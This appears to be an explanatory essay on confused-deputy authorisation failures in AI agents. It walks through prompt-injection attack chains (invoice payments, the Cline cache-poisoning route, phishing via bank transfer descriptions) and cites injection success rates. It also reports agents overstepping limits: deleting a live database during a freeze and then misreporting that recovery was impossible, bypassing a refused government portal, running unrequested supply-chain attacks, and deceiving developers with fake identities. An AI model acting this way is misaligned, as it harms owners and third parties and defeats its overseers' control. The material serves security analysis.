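An investigator who uses either bound won't miss any existing access, as long as the analysis of the code is correct. Access control lists have the same blind spot where setuid programs are involved, but they give the investigator one list per file to start from.

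### Old programs and the wrong capability

Existing programs are written to open files by name, and few owners will rewrite all their software to change that. On seL4, developers can run old Linux software in a virtual machine, which isolates its faults from the rest of the system. LionsOS runs unmodified Linux device drivers this way, though Heiser warns that they are slower and unsuitable for safety-critical devices. Rewriting can be worthwhile where the new system is simpler. A LionsOS driver for one Ethernet controller, written by a second-year student, has 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux driver.

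Hardy warned in 1988 that when systems added capabilities to traditional mechanisms, the combined disadvantages sometimes outweighed the combined advantages. This can happen in WASI. To support old C programs, its standard library keeps a table of the directories the host has opened. When a program calls `open()` with an ordinary path, the library finds a directory in the table that matches the start of the path and uses its handle.

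Suppose a host runs Hardy's compiler this way and gives it two directories, `/stats` for its own records and `/work` for the user's files. If the compiler accepts the name of the debugging file as text, a user can enter `/stats/STAT`. The library then selects the handle for `/stats`, and the compiler overwrites its statistics. The host can still keep the compiler out of every other directory, but the original attack works within the two it provided.

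Miller and colleagues compare a deputy that tries every capability it holds to a person who tries every key on the ring at a locked door. To avoid this, a deputy has to keep track of why it received each capability and use it only for that purpose. The compiler could do so by asking the user's shell to open the debugging file and pass back the handle, as in Hardy's design.

A server running on seL4 can still pick the wrong capability from a table, as Leslie pointed out about capability systems in general. Heiser states that seL4 is "not prone to confused deputy attacks" because it has no ambient authority, but that is too strong if it includes the programs that run on seL4.

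## How AI agents turn text into privileged actions

Software for AI agents usually keeps its tools in a table, much like the table of capabilities in Leslie's objection, and a language model picks a tool by name. Before it picks, the model reads text from the agent's owner, the user and often strangers.

### One tool call, step by step

Suppose the shop replaces its support program with an agent. A customer has written that a 30-dollar kettle arrived broken, and an employee asks the agent to deal with the ticket.

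The software around the model first assembles the *context*, which is all the text the model will read. It puts in the shop's standing instructions, including the 50-dollar limit, along with a description of each tool and the employee's request. After the agent fetches the ticket, the software adds the customer's complaint. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* expresses the model's next action as

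aₜ ~ f(· | p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ).

Here f is the model and p is the user's request. Tr is the record of the agent's earlier actions and their results, and M is stored memory, which includes the standing instructions. The symbol ~ means the model samples the action from a probability distribution. The complaint is part of Tr and the 50-dollar limit is part of M, so both are inputs to the same calculation. The limit makes a 400-dollar refund less likely but can't rule it out.

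Developers can mark which text came from outside and train models to give the owner's instructions priority. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that these measures impose a distinction on a technology that doesn't make one, because a model only predicts the next piece of text. By contrast, a programmer can pass a customer's text to a database separately as a value, which the database will never run as a command.

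The model then writes a tool call:

```
name:       issue_refund
arguments:  payment = "pay_8841", amount = 30
```

Nothing has happened outside the model yet. The software looks up `issue_refund` in its table, checks that the payment is text and the amount is a number, and runs the matching function, which reads the shop's payment key from an environment variable and sends the request. The payment service accepts the key and transfers 30 dollars out of the account. The software adds the reply to the context and calls the model again.

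| Step | Check | What the step contributes |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes the call | none | know-how |
| The software looks up the name | Does the agent have this tool? | permission to use the tool at all |
| The software inspects the arguments | Do they have the right types? | a well-formed request |
| The function attaches the key | none | machinery |
| The payment service inspects the key | May this key create refunds? | permission |

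None of these checks verifies that the shop authorised this refund. If the model enters an amount of 400 instead of 30, or the number of a payment from a colleague's ticket, the call still passes all of them. In a conventional program, a programmer could write the refund limit into the code as `amount <= 50`, where a customer's complaint can't change it. Here the limit appears only as a sentence in the model's context, next to the complaint.

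*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* concludes that software should treat a model's output only as an input to the authorisation decision. The service receiving the request can often identify only who holds the credential, and common permissions such as `email.send` don't specify a recipient or the task that justifies the message.

### What three frameworks leave to developers

Many developers get this loop from a *framework*, a library of ready-made code for agents. Mellafe Zuvic audited specific versions of the public code of Stripe's toolkit and two widely used frameworks, LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex. All three products limit which tools an agent can call, but by default none checks whether a particular call is authorised with the values the model has supplied.

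LangChain finds the tool by name, usually checks the form of the arguments, and then runs it. A developer can attach functions that observe each call, but their return values don't block it. LlamaIndex likewise checks that the tool exists and calls it with the model's arguments. If the tool doesn't exist, LlamaIndex reports this to the model without raising a security alert, and the model can then try another name. In either framework, developers can add a step that asks a person to approve a call, but they have to build it themselves.

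To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic connected real LangChain tools to a mock shop and fed the software a fixed model output requesting that the payout account be changed to an attacker's. LangChain's normal path made the change, while ScopeGate, a checker by the same author, blocked the same call. Because the output was fixed, the test did not depend on whether an attack could make a model produce it.

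The audit describes these defaults as a design choice that leaves authorisation to developers, and it doesn't allege a specific vulnerability in any of the products. That choice is defensible because a general-purpose library's maintainers can't know that one shop's limit is 50 dollars. But the library could block any tool that moves money until the developer supplies a rule. The audit doesn't cover how many developers had added their own checks, and later versions may have different defaults.

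### The salary request and the invoice payment

The missing check lets through two kinds of confused deputy, and a repair for one can fail completely against the other.

In the salary example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, a logged-in employee asks the agent for everyone's salaries. The request is genuine, and the agent fulfills it using rights the employee lacks. The software can prevent this by checking the employee's rights as well as the agent's, much as Hardy's compiler should have used the caller's rights to write debugging output.

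*Authorization Architectures* describes the other kind:

1. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox.
2. The agent reads a message from an outsider that contains text asking for a payment.
3. The agent passes the work to a second agent that handles finance, without passing on that the user had asked only for reading.
4. The second agent requests the payment with a valid credential.
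5. The payment service recognises the caller and pays. It has no way to know that an email prompted the request.

Checking the user's rights may not help here, because someone who handles invoices is often allowed to pay them.

| | Salary request | Invoice payment |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the action? | the user | the sender of an email |
| Did the user want it? | yes | no |
| Could the user have done it directly? | no | quite possibly |
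| Does checking the user's rights stop it? | yes | only if the user may not make payments |
| What else would a check need to know? | nothing | what the user asked for, and where the instruction came from |

The agent can't simply ignore every instruction from outside. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* gives the example of a user who asks a cooking assistant to follow a recipe from a website. The recipe's oven temperature is an instruction from a stranger, and the assistant ought to follow it. The paper therefore counts an action as indirect prompt injection only if two things are true. The instruction came from a source s outside the set of authenticated sources, and the action does not serve the user's task:

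s ∉ S_auth and Hₐ(aₜ, Trₜ₋₁, o₀) = 0.

Here o₀ is the task the user set, and Hₐ is a function that returns 1 if the action serves it and 0 if it doesn't. A payment doesn't serve a request for a summary, so the invoice example meets both conditions. Real systems can only approximate Hₐ, for example by using another model to judge the action.

The definition works less well if the user asks the agent to *pay* the invoices and one of them lists an attacker's account number. Paying invoices is the task, and every legitimate invoice also specifies where to send the money. In a similar example from the paper, text on a recipe website instructs the cooking assistant to use a particular one of the user's payment methods. The paper treats this as a violation because only the user should choose the payment method. But it also accepts that the purchase serves the task, and its formal condition on sources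 permits any outside instruction that leads to an action that serves the task, so the condition permits the paper's own example. To rule the example out, someone would have to define the task as "buy the ingredients with the usual card", and users rarely specify that.

David C passes on a simpler rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The salary agent would then have only the employee's access, and an agent reading a stranger's email would have no payment tool. The rule handles both examples without anyone having to judge what serves the task. But it also stops an agent from paying a supplier's invoice after reading it, which many owners will want an agent to do.

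### How often models attempt the call

Mellafe Zuvic's audit draws on the same author's tests of 27 models with *task-aligned* injections, which present the harmful action as something the user's task requires. On average, the 12 low-cost models attempted the unauthorised action in 60.3% of trials, and the 15 flagship models in 18.9%. Individual models ranged from a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which never attempted it, to GPT-4o mini, which attempted it in every trial.

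In separate runs, some models received the same request both as a crude demand and in its task-aligned form:

| Model | Crude demand | Task-aligned |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 0.283 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.000 | 0.571 |
| Mistral Large | 0.027 | 0.459 |
| Latam-GPT, in English | 0.320 | 0.520 |
| Latam-GPT, in Spanish | 0.240 | 0.040 |

So a model that ignores crude demands may still comply when the attacker's action looks like part of the job, as changing the account number would. The Spanish result was the opposite, but Mellafe Zuvic tested a compressed version of Latam-GPT without its built-in format for tool calls, so the model may have resisted the attack or just struggled to write a valid call.

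These figures need independent confirmation. One author wrote all the attacks, delivered them in the same way and tested only single exchanges. The tests ran in a sandbox where no money could move, so the scores count attempts, not successful thefts. The group averages have no confidence intervals, and both groups contain models with high scores. The author also classified models as low-cost by judging which ones suit high-volume work, not by checking which ones companies use. The tests are good evidence that some models will often attempt an unauthorised call, but weaker evidence that price predicts which ones.

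A large public competition produced much lower success rates. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models, of which 8,648, or about 3.2 percent, succeeded. Rates ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The competition set a stricter standard for success, requiring an attack to cause the harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. Its total also includes all the failed attempts by participants who were still working out what to try, whereas Mellafe Zuvic's trials used a prepared form of attack.

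Even the lowest of these rates gives little protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* at 0.005, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 139 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from failures and owners can block a sender who keeps failing. But an inbox or a public complaints form will accept 139 messages, and the attack would succeed if one of the shop's agents acted on just one of them.

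### Disclosures from Cline and Bunq

In February 2026 someone published an unauthorised version of Cline, an AI coding assistant, through npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives the company's account. Two months earlier, Cline had set up an automated GitHub job in which an agent sorted incoming bug reports. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent that read it could run shell commands.

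The job's listed permissions were modest. It could read the project's code and write to its bug reports, but it couldn't change the code or publish anything. However, it shared a *cache*, a store of reusable files, with the job that built Cline's nightly releases. Rizwan describes how an attacker could have used this:

1. Text in the title of a bug report leads the agent to run the attacker's commands.
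2. The commands fill the cache until GitHub discards the legitimate files, then leave altered files under the names the release job expects.
3. The release job loads the altered files and runs the attacker's code, with access to Cline's publishing credentials.

The sorting job had no permission to use those credentials, but in Miller and Shapiro's wider sense it had authority over them through the cache. A review of its listed permissions would have missed this. Rizwan concludes that giving such an agent shell access was equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access. More generally, David C advises designers to assume that an injection could let an attacker do anything they could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

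Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, but Cline did not act until he published it on 9 February. The company then removed the job within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. It deleted the wrong npm token, but the replacement looked complete because a management page listed no active tokens. On 17 February someone used the token that was still active to publish a version that installed OpenClaw, a separate and harmless program, on users' machines. Cline withdrew that version after about eight hours.

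Rizwan does not say how that person got the token. In a statement in the AI Incident Database, Khan says he tested the attack on a copy of the project, not on Cline's own repository. The case therefore documents a working route from a bug report to publishing rights and a real misuse of those rights, but not that the intruder took that route. Either way, the last step was a takeover, because whoever held the token could publish without involving an agent.

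An agent can also help an attacker without having a powerful tool. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a weakness they found in testing an online bank's assistant. An attacker sends the victim two euro cents and writes instructions in the transfer's description. When the victim later asks the assistant about recent transactions, the software puts that description into the context, and the assistant can then deliver a personalised phishing message. The attacker gains no access to the account but can address the customer inside the bank's own app. Vissers and Van hamme work for the security company that Bunq used, and they do not report an actual theft.

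Attackers have also tried to get payments from agents. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into sending cryptocurrency. The hidden text alone doesn't establish that any agent paid.

### The amplification argument

Failures of this kind long predate language models, since earlier programs also misused their permissions when following other people's instructions. The argument that agents make the problem worse starts with the permissions that people and programs have but don't need.

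Suppose an employee at the shop was mistakenly given permission to change the payout settings through an old administration page. She doesn't know the page exists, and learning how it works would take an afternoon, so the permission goes unused for years and nobody notices the mistake. The shop then gives an agent the same access, with a description of the page as one of its tools. The agent can compose a valid request immediately. If its first approach to a task fails, it tries others, and it may take the payout account number from a message in the ticket queue. On this view, employees' ignorance of their permissions and the effort needed to use them acted as an informal layer of access control, which agents remove.

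The premise about the past is an inference. It fits ordinary experience of offices, but the tests described here covered only agents, not human employees. It holds less well for outsiders, who have always had a reason to look for forgotten permissions. It also holds less well for scripts, which have long repeated requests quickly, though only the requests that somebody thought to write.

The claim that models supply know-how has firmer support, since an agent that couldn't compose requests from tool descriptions wouldn't work. The number of available tools is also growing. *Authorization Architectures* cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to software. A rising share of these tools take actions. Agents may also reduce what attackers need to learn, though this is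 again an inference. Tymshare's user had to find out the name `(SYSX)BILL`, whereas someone writing to an agent that can search files might only have to describe the billing records.

The injection tests and the two disclosures support the claim that agents take targets from the text they read. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that they try many routes, using 544 simulated tasks with no attacker. Each task offers six tools that could all complete it, three of them with more power than it needs. In one task, the agent has to change an employee's manager. It can use the normal personnel system, or it can write directly to the database and skip the usual checks. The ordinary tools return a temporary error at first, such as a message about maintenance.

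Six of the 11 models used an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30 percent of tasks before trying every ordinary one. The rate was 64.9 percent for Qwen3-8B, a small model, and under 10 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Errors made this more likely. GPT-5.2 used a powerful tool immediately in five tasks, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. *FORTIS* (2026), another benchmark without attackers, found related behavior. For example, when a request covered several items, models chose a tool with access to all of them instead of using a narrower tool repeatedly.

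These results support part of the claim. The agents switched routes when one failed, often to a more powerful one. But the benchmark's designers gave them the powerful tools, so the results don't show that agents go looking for forgotten permissions. They also don't show that total misuse has risen, which would require comparing the same organisation before and after it adopted agents. An owner could also give an agent fewer rights than the employee it assists, which would make the argument much weaker.

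Telling agents how much power each tool has can also reduce misuse. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same 544 tasks on eight models and added a label to each tool, such as "write, cost 3/10" or "administer, cost 8/10". The labels reduced premature use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant labels about response times had no such effect. On most models, however, the privilege labels alone mainly delayed the switch to powerful tools until every ordinary tool had failed once, even though a second try would have worked.

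Adding an instruction to use the least powerful tool helped further. With the best-performing combination of model, labels and instruction, the share of tasks completed without a powerful tool rose from 18.8 to 51.1 percent. In the remaining 48.9 percent, the agent either used a powerful tool or failed to finish. Parkinson and colleagues recommend using labels, which are easy to add, alongside outside enforcement, because a model can ignore them.

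## AI agents that exceed their authority without an attacker

The agents that Yang and colleagues tested switched to more powerful tools after a few temporary errors, with no outsider trying to mislead them. Overreach usually begins this way, while an agent is pursuing an ordinary goal. The owner states the limits only in words, or not at all, and the agent's permissions allow more than the owner intended. When the approved method is slow or blocked, the easiest way to finish may be one that the permissions allow but the owner did not intend.

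Suppose the shop's manager tells its agent to close every open complaint by Friday. One customer demands a 400 dollar refund, which is over the agent's limit. The agent can pass the complaint to an employee, who may not reply in time, or pay the refund and close the complaint immediately.

When no attacker is involved, the agent itself chooses the target while working on the task its owner set. Every instruction is genuine, so a defence that traces where instructions came from can't detect the problem. That defence can help against prompt injection, where an outsider chooses the target and the owner can look for instructions from strangers.

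OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, attributes most misaligned behaviour in coding work to a mix of overeagerness to finish the task and the assumption that an action is allowed unless explicitly and unambiguously prohibited. An access matrix has the opposite default, since an empty cell means no access.

To estimate how often this happens, OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, with another model simulating the tools' responses. An automated monitor flagged 34 of GPT-6 Astra's runs (0.063 percent) as serious, meaning that a reasonable user would probably not expect the behaviour and would strongly object to it. It flagged 73 runs (0.135 percent) by Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one flagged run, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra found a secret key in a service's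 settings and used it to read Slack messages as that service. In another, the user wanted test accounts added to a workspace. Astra was denied access through the normal route, so it tried to create the accounts directly in the database through an administrative connection.

The Slack case was privilege escalation as well as overreach. Such cases were rare, but at Astra's rate an organisation that ran 10,000 similar tasks each week would have about six a week. OpenAI cautions that its internal traffic differs from its customers'.

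### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with an agent from Replit, whose service writes and runs programs from requests in plain English. According to his public posts during the project, he had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent nevertheless ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

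The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent's connection to the live database still accepted destructive commands. Lemkin complained that Replit gave him no way to enforce a freeze. The agent had presumably needed to change the database earlier in the project, so a permission that had been reasonable became too broad when the freeze began.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable" and should never have been possible. Replit began separating development databases from live ones automatically and promised a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. Both changes limit the agent's permissions, but Lemkin objected just as much to its behaviour, because it had ignored his instruction and then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. He recovered it with Replit's rollback function.

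Nobody has established why the agent ran the command. When Lemkin asked, it replied that it had panicked. The model generated that explanation afterwards, just as it generated the false statement about the rollback, so the explanation is poor evidence of the cause. The public evidence, mainly Lemkin's screenshots and Masad's replies, doesn't show whether the freeze instruction was still in the model's context when the agent deleted the data.

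### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent first failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare portal, which belongs to a different agency, Services Australia. According to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*, the portal denied the agent's request and the agent got around the restriction.

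OpenAI later told Services Australia that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public interface, without an account or password. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records, and Australia's defence minister, Richard Marles, said the portal held only aggregated statistics.

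Services Australia had authorised the public to request published figures, but a flaw let the same interface do much more. OpenAI couldn't have authorised the agent to open the other files, because they weren't OpenAI's. The Replit agent misused access it already had, whereas this agent gained access nobody had granted, so its overreach was also privilege escalation.

It is less clear what OpenAI told the agent about limits. Reports describe the research topic but no instruction about what to do when a website refused access. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its models "took actions we did not intend", but this does not show what OpenAI had instructed them to do. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that clear barriers had told the agent no and that it had not accepted the answer, in remarks that bzh.life's *ШІ-агент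 OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* relays from Reuters.

Accounts also differ on what the agent did elsewhere. Australian officials said its dealings with three other government websites involved only authorised access to public information, while Information Age's timeline includes the failed attempt to get the Institute's non-public data. Both may be right if the officials were describing only successful access.

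Nobody at Services Australia noticed the breach in June. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs, but the company did not email the agency until 10 September. It sent the email to an address for public tip-offs, and staff opened it the next day.

### The British tests

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set AI agents hacking challenges inside simulated networks. AISI says it tested seven models over 122 runs. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. The instructions identified the simulated networks as in scope and listed several other systems as out of scope. But AISI had also given the agents live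 internet access so that they could download tools, and OpenAI notes that AISI had not explicitly told them how they could and could not use that access.

AISI then built a test around incidents of this kind. The agent receives a difficult security challenge, learns that earlier attempts failed, and finds internet access that seems to be on by accident. There is no real network, and other language models write the replies to all the agent's tool calls. AISI also switched off the *cyber classifiers*, filters that normally block such activity. It measured how often each model completed a *supply-chain attack* (planting harmful code in software that other people rely on) against a target outside the challenge.

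Before its release, GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested supply chain attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Completing an attack takes skill, and the count excludes failed attempts, so the gap between Astra and Sol combines a difference in ability with any difference in willingness to exceed its authority. However, AISI found that Astra also carried out a range of other unsanctioned activities more often, such as creating fake identities to deceive developers, which makes ability alone a less likely explanation.

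The wording of the instructions had a large effect. In results that AISI supplied for Astra's system card, the model went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4 percent) when they ruled it out more explicitly. Both rates are well below AISI's later figure of 29.2 percent, probably because AISI used different scenarios or counting rules for that figure, so the two sets of results shouldn't be combined.

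Unclear instructions are only part of the explanation. In a group of runs that AISI selected as more likely to go out of bounds, Astra's written reasoning addressed the scope of the task every time, so the model had not overlooked it. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that Astra justified its actions as harmless or not forbidden. This fits the tendency OpenAI describes to treat whatever the instructions leave out as allowed.

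Astra also asked the user for permission in 81 percent of runs, according to the system card. It got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Nobody entitled to decide had considered the request, so the reply did not authorise the attack, though an employee who got that answer from a manager might also conclude that the decision was now theirs. Sol and GPT-5.5, which attacked less often, never asked for permission.

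AISI considers *simulation awareness* the main limitation. Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has correctly concluded that its environment is simulated, the results are much weaker evidence about what it would do in a real one. According to the system card, the results should not be dismissed, because models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they went out of bounds. A developer can cause the same mistake. Anthropic reports four incidents in which Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet.

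The test can show that overreach happens under these conditions and that clearer wording makes it rarer. It can't show how often overreach happens in everyday use, because AISI chose a known kind of failure, a very difficult task and a model without its usual safeguards. OpenAI's own tests rank the two models in the opposite order. One OpenAI test places a model in an office setting immediately after it has received a warning or been refused access. Sol looked for a workaround in 64 percent of runs, and Astra in 19 percent. Both rankings could be correct, because a model may respect a refusal it has just received and still exceed a limit it has to infer from the task.

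### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, the day AISI published its results, OpenAI said it had shelved Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

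reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's report, gives more detail. GPT-6.1 Astra went ahead with tasks without first asking the user, and in some cases it tried to use outside tools and services even when this might have been unsafe. It had improved on what Jain called laziness. She described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and getting it to continue when it meets an obstacle.

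The trade-off arises because persistence and overreach both involve trying another route after a failure. A good agent should keep going after a maintenance error but stop after an access refusal, and the two can look similar in a tool's text output. The accounts of the decision include no test scores, so outsiders can't judge how far the model fell short.

OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports OpenAI's claim that the public version has stricter safeguards against higher-risk cybersecurity requests. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that a version without those safeguards broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in all 12 attempts. That result measures the model's ability but does not show whether it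 stays within its authorised tasks better than GPT-6.1 did.

### Permission settings or model behaviour

Some observers see overreach mainly as a mistake by whoever set the permissions. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, pointed out that AISI had given its agents open internet access in July and disabled their cyber classifiers. He found it "entirely unsurprising" that they attacked real targets. On this view, owners should make it impossible for an agent to take any action that they never want to happen.

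This explains the Replit case well, because a separate live database would have survived whatever the model did. It also gives the owner something to fix without finding out why a model behaved as it did. But it can't explain why three models completed attacks at rates of 0, 6.3 and 29.2 percent in the same test. It also doesn't fully explain the Medicare breach, where the portal had already refused access and a flaw let the agent in anyway. OpenAI could have blocked its agent from the internet, but research on public spending requires sending requests to public websites, and the agent broke in through a public interface.

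Others emphasise the model's failure to respect limits. IT Brief UK reports that AISI attributed the July incident to the agent's persistent pursuit of its assigned objective. This explanation accounts for the differences between models and for the Replit agent's disregard of a clear instruction. It fits the July tests less well, because the agents had no explicit rule about using the internet. It fits Anthropic's incidents least well, because Claude's instructions implied that there were no real systems to harm, so attacking what it found did not clearly break a stated limit.

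| Case | What the agent knew about the limit | What tighter permissions could have done | Explanation that fits badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Lemkin had declared a freeze | protected the live data | neither |
| Medicare | the portal had refused access | blocked the agent, but perhaps also its research | permissions alone |
| AISI, July | some systems were out of scope, but internet use had no explicit rule | kept the agents off the internet | disregard of a stated limit |
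| AISI, simulation with explicit scope | the internet was out of scope | blocked the route, if the barrier held | permissions alone |
| Anthropic | the instructions described a simulation without internet | kept the agents off the internet | disregard of a stated limit |

Another set of OpenAI's tests helps distinguish models that lack instructions from models that fail to follow them. The company gave its models office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but each task could be completed safely. It ran the tests with and without a *confirmation policy*, a written instruction specifying when the model must get the user's approval.

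| Unintended outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |

Writing the limit down prevented more than half of Sol's failures, which suggests that many of them came from missing instructions. It made little difference to Astra's overall failure rate, which was already low. Preventing the failures that remain despite a written limit will probably require a better model or a check outside the model.

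Both remedies have drawbacks. Jain's trade-off suggests that training a model to stop more readily could make it give up on legitimate work. Tighter permissions can also block legitimate work, such as the refunds that the shop's agent must be able to issue. They also depend on barriers that hold, and AISI warns that isolating a model from other systems may become less reliable as models get better at escaping. In October, following the July incident, AISI published an update on the security of its test environments and a separate investigation of why Anthropic's Mythos 5, the model behind most of the unsanctioned actions, had pursued an attack.

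The shop can tighten its agent's permissions in an afternoon, but it can't retrain the model. Services Australia couldn't restrict or retrain OpenAI's agent. It could only repair its own server, and it didn't know about the flaw until OpenAI emailed it 12 weeks later.

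## Delegating limited authority to agents and services

Permission to do something does not always include permission to let somebody else do it. Carol may change the shop's payout settings, but nobody has told her she may lend her login to a colleague or an agent. Lampson's 1971 access matrix separated these two permissions. A right in the matrix could carry a copy flag, and only a subject whose right had the flag could give that right to another subject. A password has no such flag, so anyone who knows it can use all the rights attached to it and pass them on.

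On 29 October 2026 WIRED reported that a contractor for the consulting company Accenture had given an AI coding agent administrative access to a Pentagon system (summarised in Constantin, 2026, *Accenture contractor’s Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network*). The system runs on NIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for unclassified information, and holds sensitive data that several intelligence agencies use. The contractor connected the system to a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and supplied a login so that the agent could write code and set up cloud servers. The agent ran there for two months and appears to have sent the login, other passwords and a map of the network to an outside website.

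The report rests on unnamed sources. Accenture says that the allegations "were thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit", but it has not named the investigators. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System Used* notes that the company did not say whether it denies the connection itself. There is no public evidence that anyone exploited the leaked information.

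If the report is accurate, the contractor's permission to administer the system did not by itself include permission to give an agent the login. The system could not enforce that limit, because it received a valid login whether the contractor or the agent was using it. A rule against delegation is hard to enforce anyway, because the contractor could have kept the password and typed in every command the agent suggested, though a person would then at least have seen each command. Organisations that want people to stop lending logins therefore need to offer them a more limited way to delegate.

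### Borrowed logins, shared accounts and named agents

An agent can reach a service by using the user's login, by using an account that it also uses for other users' requests, or by signing in as itself and stating whom it acts for. Suppose Emily works for a software company and asks its AI assistant to open a dashboard that shows how a customer, Acme, uses the product.

| | Emily's login | Shared service account | Assistant's own identity, acting for Emily |
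|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the service sees | Emily | `reports-bot` | the assistant and Emily |
| Whose rights it can check | Emily's | the account's | both, and whether this assistant may act for Emily |
| What the log records | Emily opened it | `reports-bot` opened it | the assistant opened it for Emily |
| How to cut off the agent | change Emily's password | disable the account for everyone | disable the assistant, or only its right to act for Emily |

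An agent with a shared account usually needs the combined rights of everyone it serves, so an employee can use it to obtain information, such as salaries, that she isn't allowed to see herself. Letting the agent log in as the employee avoids that problem but allows it to do everything she can do.

The internet standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) distinguishes *impersonation* from *delegation*. If the assistant impersonates Emily, the service cannot distinguish between them. Under delegation, the assistant keeps its own identity, and the service can identify it as acting for her. The system can limit impersonation to certain rights, a short period or a single use, so it need not be as broad as a borrowed password. But even then, the log attributes the assistant's mistakes to Emily.

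The account an agent uses matters when the agent tries something nobody asked for. In *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an opinion piece in Biometric Update, product leader Vivek Vuppala describes testing an assistant that could file access requests. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant skipped the request and tried to change the permissions directly. With a shared administrator account, the change would look legitimate in the log, and nothing would record who had wanted it or whether anyone had approved it.

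### One request for one dashboard

Suppose Emily can't yet view the Acme dashboard and asks the assistant to get access for her. Many services would handle this with *OAuth*, a family of standards that lets a program use an account without its password. An *authorisation server* issues the program an access token, which the program presents when it uses the service. The token carries one or more *scopes*, which are short labels for kinds of access.

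If the assistant's token has the scope `access.manage`, the service checks that the token is valid and has this scope. The dashboard, the person and the level of access arrive separately, as ordinary text in the request. In a company with 200 dashboards, 40 employees and two levels of access, the same token would let the assistant make

200 × 40 × 2 = 16,000

different grants, and Emily asked for one. The assistant could give a stranger editing rights to the payroll dashboard by changing three words. As with the shop's refund key, the authority is ambient in practice even though every request presents a token.

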